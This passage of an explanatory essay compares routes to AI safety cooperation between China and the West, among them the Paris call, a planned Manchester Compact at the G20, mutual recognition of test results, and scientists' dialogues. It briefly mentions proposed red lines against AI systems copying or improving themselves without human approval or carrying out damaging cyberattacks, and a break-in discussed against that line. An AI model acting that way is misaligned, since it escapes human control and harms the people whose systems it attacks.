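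In September, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV was harsher. It accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Paris call, and neither offers its models in China, so a Chinese official could fairly describe the call as rules written with the help of companies that refuse to serve Chinese customers.

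China has joined international bodies whose main rules others had already written. It became a member of the Financial Action Task Force in 2007 and of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 2009, long after they were founded. Chinese banks wanted to do business abroad, and membership gave China a say in later rules. An AI coalition would give China less reason to join as long as Chinese developers can sell or give away their models without the coalition's approval.

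Governments could also invite China at the start, as Britain did for the Bletchley summit in 2023. The Japan Times' *China, U.S. and EU agree to work together on AI safety* (2023) describes a Chinese vice minister joining American and European leaders there, a first for Western efforts on AI safety. The declaration China signed imposed no obligations, so it is weak evidence that early invitations produce agreement on demanding rules. Inviting China early also gives it a chance to delay agreement on the text, which is one reason coalitions start without it.

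A coalition could reduce the problem by settling only the parts that China has little reason to dispute, such as the form for an incident report. It could leave thresholds until China takes part, and promise a review at which new members could propose changes on equal terms. This is not yet difficult for the Paris call, since its promises are still general. Reopening the rules would be harder once auditors and insurers had built their work around them.

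### The Manchester Compact

The G20 avoids the problem of a late invitation because China and the United States are both members. Britain takes over the presidency in December 2026, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

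10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the December summit near Miami. The institute has a strong claim to do this work because its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

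Few people know what form the Compact will take. Politico's reporting, summarised by Enikos, suggests that Britain will avoid any big move at the Miami summit and start private talks instead. Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's G20 presidency in 2009 to organise a response to the financial crisis. That precedent is encouraging because the Financial Stability Board, set up that year, included China from the start and needed no treaty. But in 2009 the United States had a banking collapse at home and wanted stricter rules, whereas Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

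In September, G20 members endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", which ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for it. *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*, in The Indian Express, reports that Kratsios told reporters China had signed, though he did not provide a copy of the document. The principles are not binding, and leaders are due to adopt them formally at the Miami summit. Britain would therefore have about 11 months to persuade the same countries to support independent checks on developers. Such checks could be compatible with the principles if existing bodies, such as the safety institutes, carried them out.

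Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is more optimistic about the forum. The paper reviews 71 official documents, from China's 2016 presidency to Brazil's in 2024, and finds no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. This shows that China and the United States can agree on wording in the G20 under very different governments. It is weaker evidence that they can agree on rules, because diplomats routinely remove hostile phrases from a communiqué that everyone must approve.

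Britain is also an awkward host for a neutral agreement. In September Burnham announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI, The Business Times reported in *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The British government wants to promote cooperation but worries that signing formal agreements now would alienate the White House, according to an Armenian translation of a Politico article. This may explain why Britain signed neither the September appeal nor the Paris call. Politico also reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had cleared them. If that continues, the institute will be writing standards for models it can't always examine.

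The British government has also talked of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National. The strongest objection to the plan is that Trump or Xi can block a Compact that needs every G20 member. If the Compact goes ahead without them, it loses the G20's main advantage, which is that China already has a seat, and becomes another version of the Paris call.

### Could the two blocs accept each other's tests?

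WAICO members and the network of safety institutes could stay separate and recognise each other's test results. As of early December 2026, neither organisation nor any government appears to have proposed this. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* comes closest, recommending that the networks through which countries accept each other's accredited auditors should cover AI. A 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization applies the same principle more ambitiously, by certifying whole countries.

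Certifiers can already use foreign test results for ordinary products. For example, a laboratory in Shenzhen can test a phone charger under an International Electrotechnical Commission scheme, and certifiers in other member countries, including the United States, can use its report instead of repeating the tests. For AI, the two blocs would first have to agree on a test and try it on the same model.

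Suppose the test has 200 hacking tasks, and a model that completes more than 40% of them needs extra safeguards. Testers in Shanghai record 60 successes (30%) and testers in London record 90 (45%), so the model passes only in Shanghai. The standard error of each score is √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the share of tasks completed, which gives 3.2 percentage points for Shanghai and 3.5 for London. The standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so the 15-point gap is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. The London team probably gave the model better tools or more attempts. Until the teams agreed on those details, a British regulator could learn little from a Chinese pass.

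The practical objection to mutual recognition is that neither bloc has a certificate for the other to recognise. The institutes study models but do not certify them, and WAICO has no testing role. Each bloc would also need the right to reject results it doubted, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX while the American regulator still said the plane was safe.

If someone did propose it, a trial could start with a few countries and one narrow test. Kenya is involved in both groups, and the standard formats planned in Paris would let Chinese testers see how Western evaluators report their work. Accepting China's invitation to join WAICO would require a much bigger political decision from Washington.

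### Scientists' dialogues

Researchers have agreed on more than their governments have, partly because they do not have to carry out what they recommend. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since 2023, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. These included copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own.

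The red lines were more specific than anything the two governments have agreed about civilian AI, but they were unenforceable. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in did enough damage to cross the line on cyberattacks, and the scientists had no way to find out from OpenAI or to demand a response.

Chinese and Western researchers also collaborate on papers. The most relevant is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), which proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. It is dated 2025 but appeared online in November 2026. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation based in Beijing, published it. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud,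 Tencent and ZTE, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil, but everyone in the writing group worked for an institution in China.

The paper argues that no country can manage AI's risks alone. It identifies four difficulties: the uncertainty of the technology, unequal levels of development, unclear responsibilities among companies and governments, and geopolitical division. It reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from the OECD's monitor of news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects greater press interest.

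Zeng and colleagues draw lessons from the IAEA's combination of inspection and technical help, the IPCC's scientific assessments, the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement and the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on reporting epidemics. The WHO rules come closest to an AI incident rule because they oblige a state to warn others about an event on its own territory. But a duty to report can achieve little when a government controls access to the evidence. The WHO team tracing the origin of covid-19 did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases.

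The paper would face the same objection in Washington that the Paris call faces in Beijing. It criticises export controls and "technological blockades" without naming the United States, and takes "a shared future for humankind", one of Xi's slogans, as its guiding vision. American officials who reject global governance would see the paper as setting out Chinese terms, despite its British co-author. The scientific content is easier to separate from the politics. Both governments could use an agreed method for measuring whether a model can copy itself, for example, without endorsing the institutions the paper recommends.

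### How do the routes compare?

| Route | Who takes part | What they promise | Who checks | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | US and Chinese governments | To talk | Nobody | No joint statement |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over nuclear launches | Nobody | China's first such statement |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and Chinese governments | Regular talks and warnings of serious incidents | Each side for itself | Agreed, with key terms undefined |
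| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | By Bessent's account, humans in military decisions; Xinhua speaks of human control of AI | Nobody | Two differing accounts |
| September call, 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | To work for common standards and explore a global institution | Nobody yet | A text open to more signatures |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies, four other groups | Outside evaluation, early warnings and ways to shut models down | Independent evaluators, with some results public | Signed; no timetable or sanctions |
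| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | G20 members, or those willing | Human control, incident reports and independent checks | Not settled | Four aims; draft standards due in December |
| Recognition of tests between blocs | WAICO members and the safety institutes, in theory | To accept each other's results | Each bloc's testers | No formal proposal |
| Scientists' dialogues and joint papers | Researchers from China, the West and elsewhere | Nothing binding; they recommend red lines and institutions | Nobody | Shared red lines and a proposed UN-centred framework |
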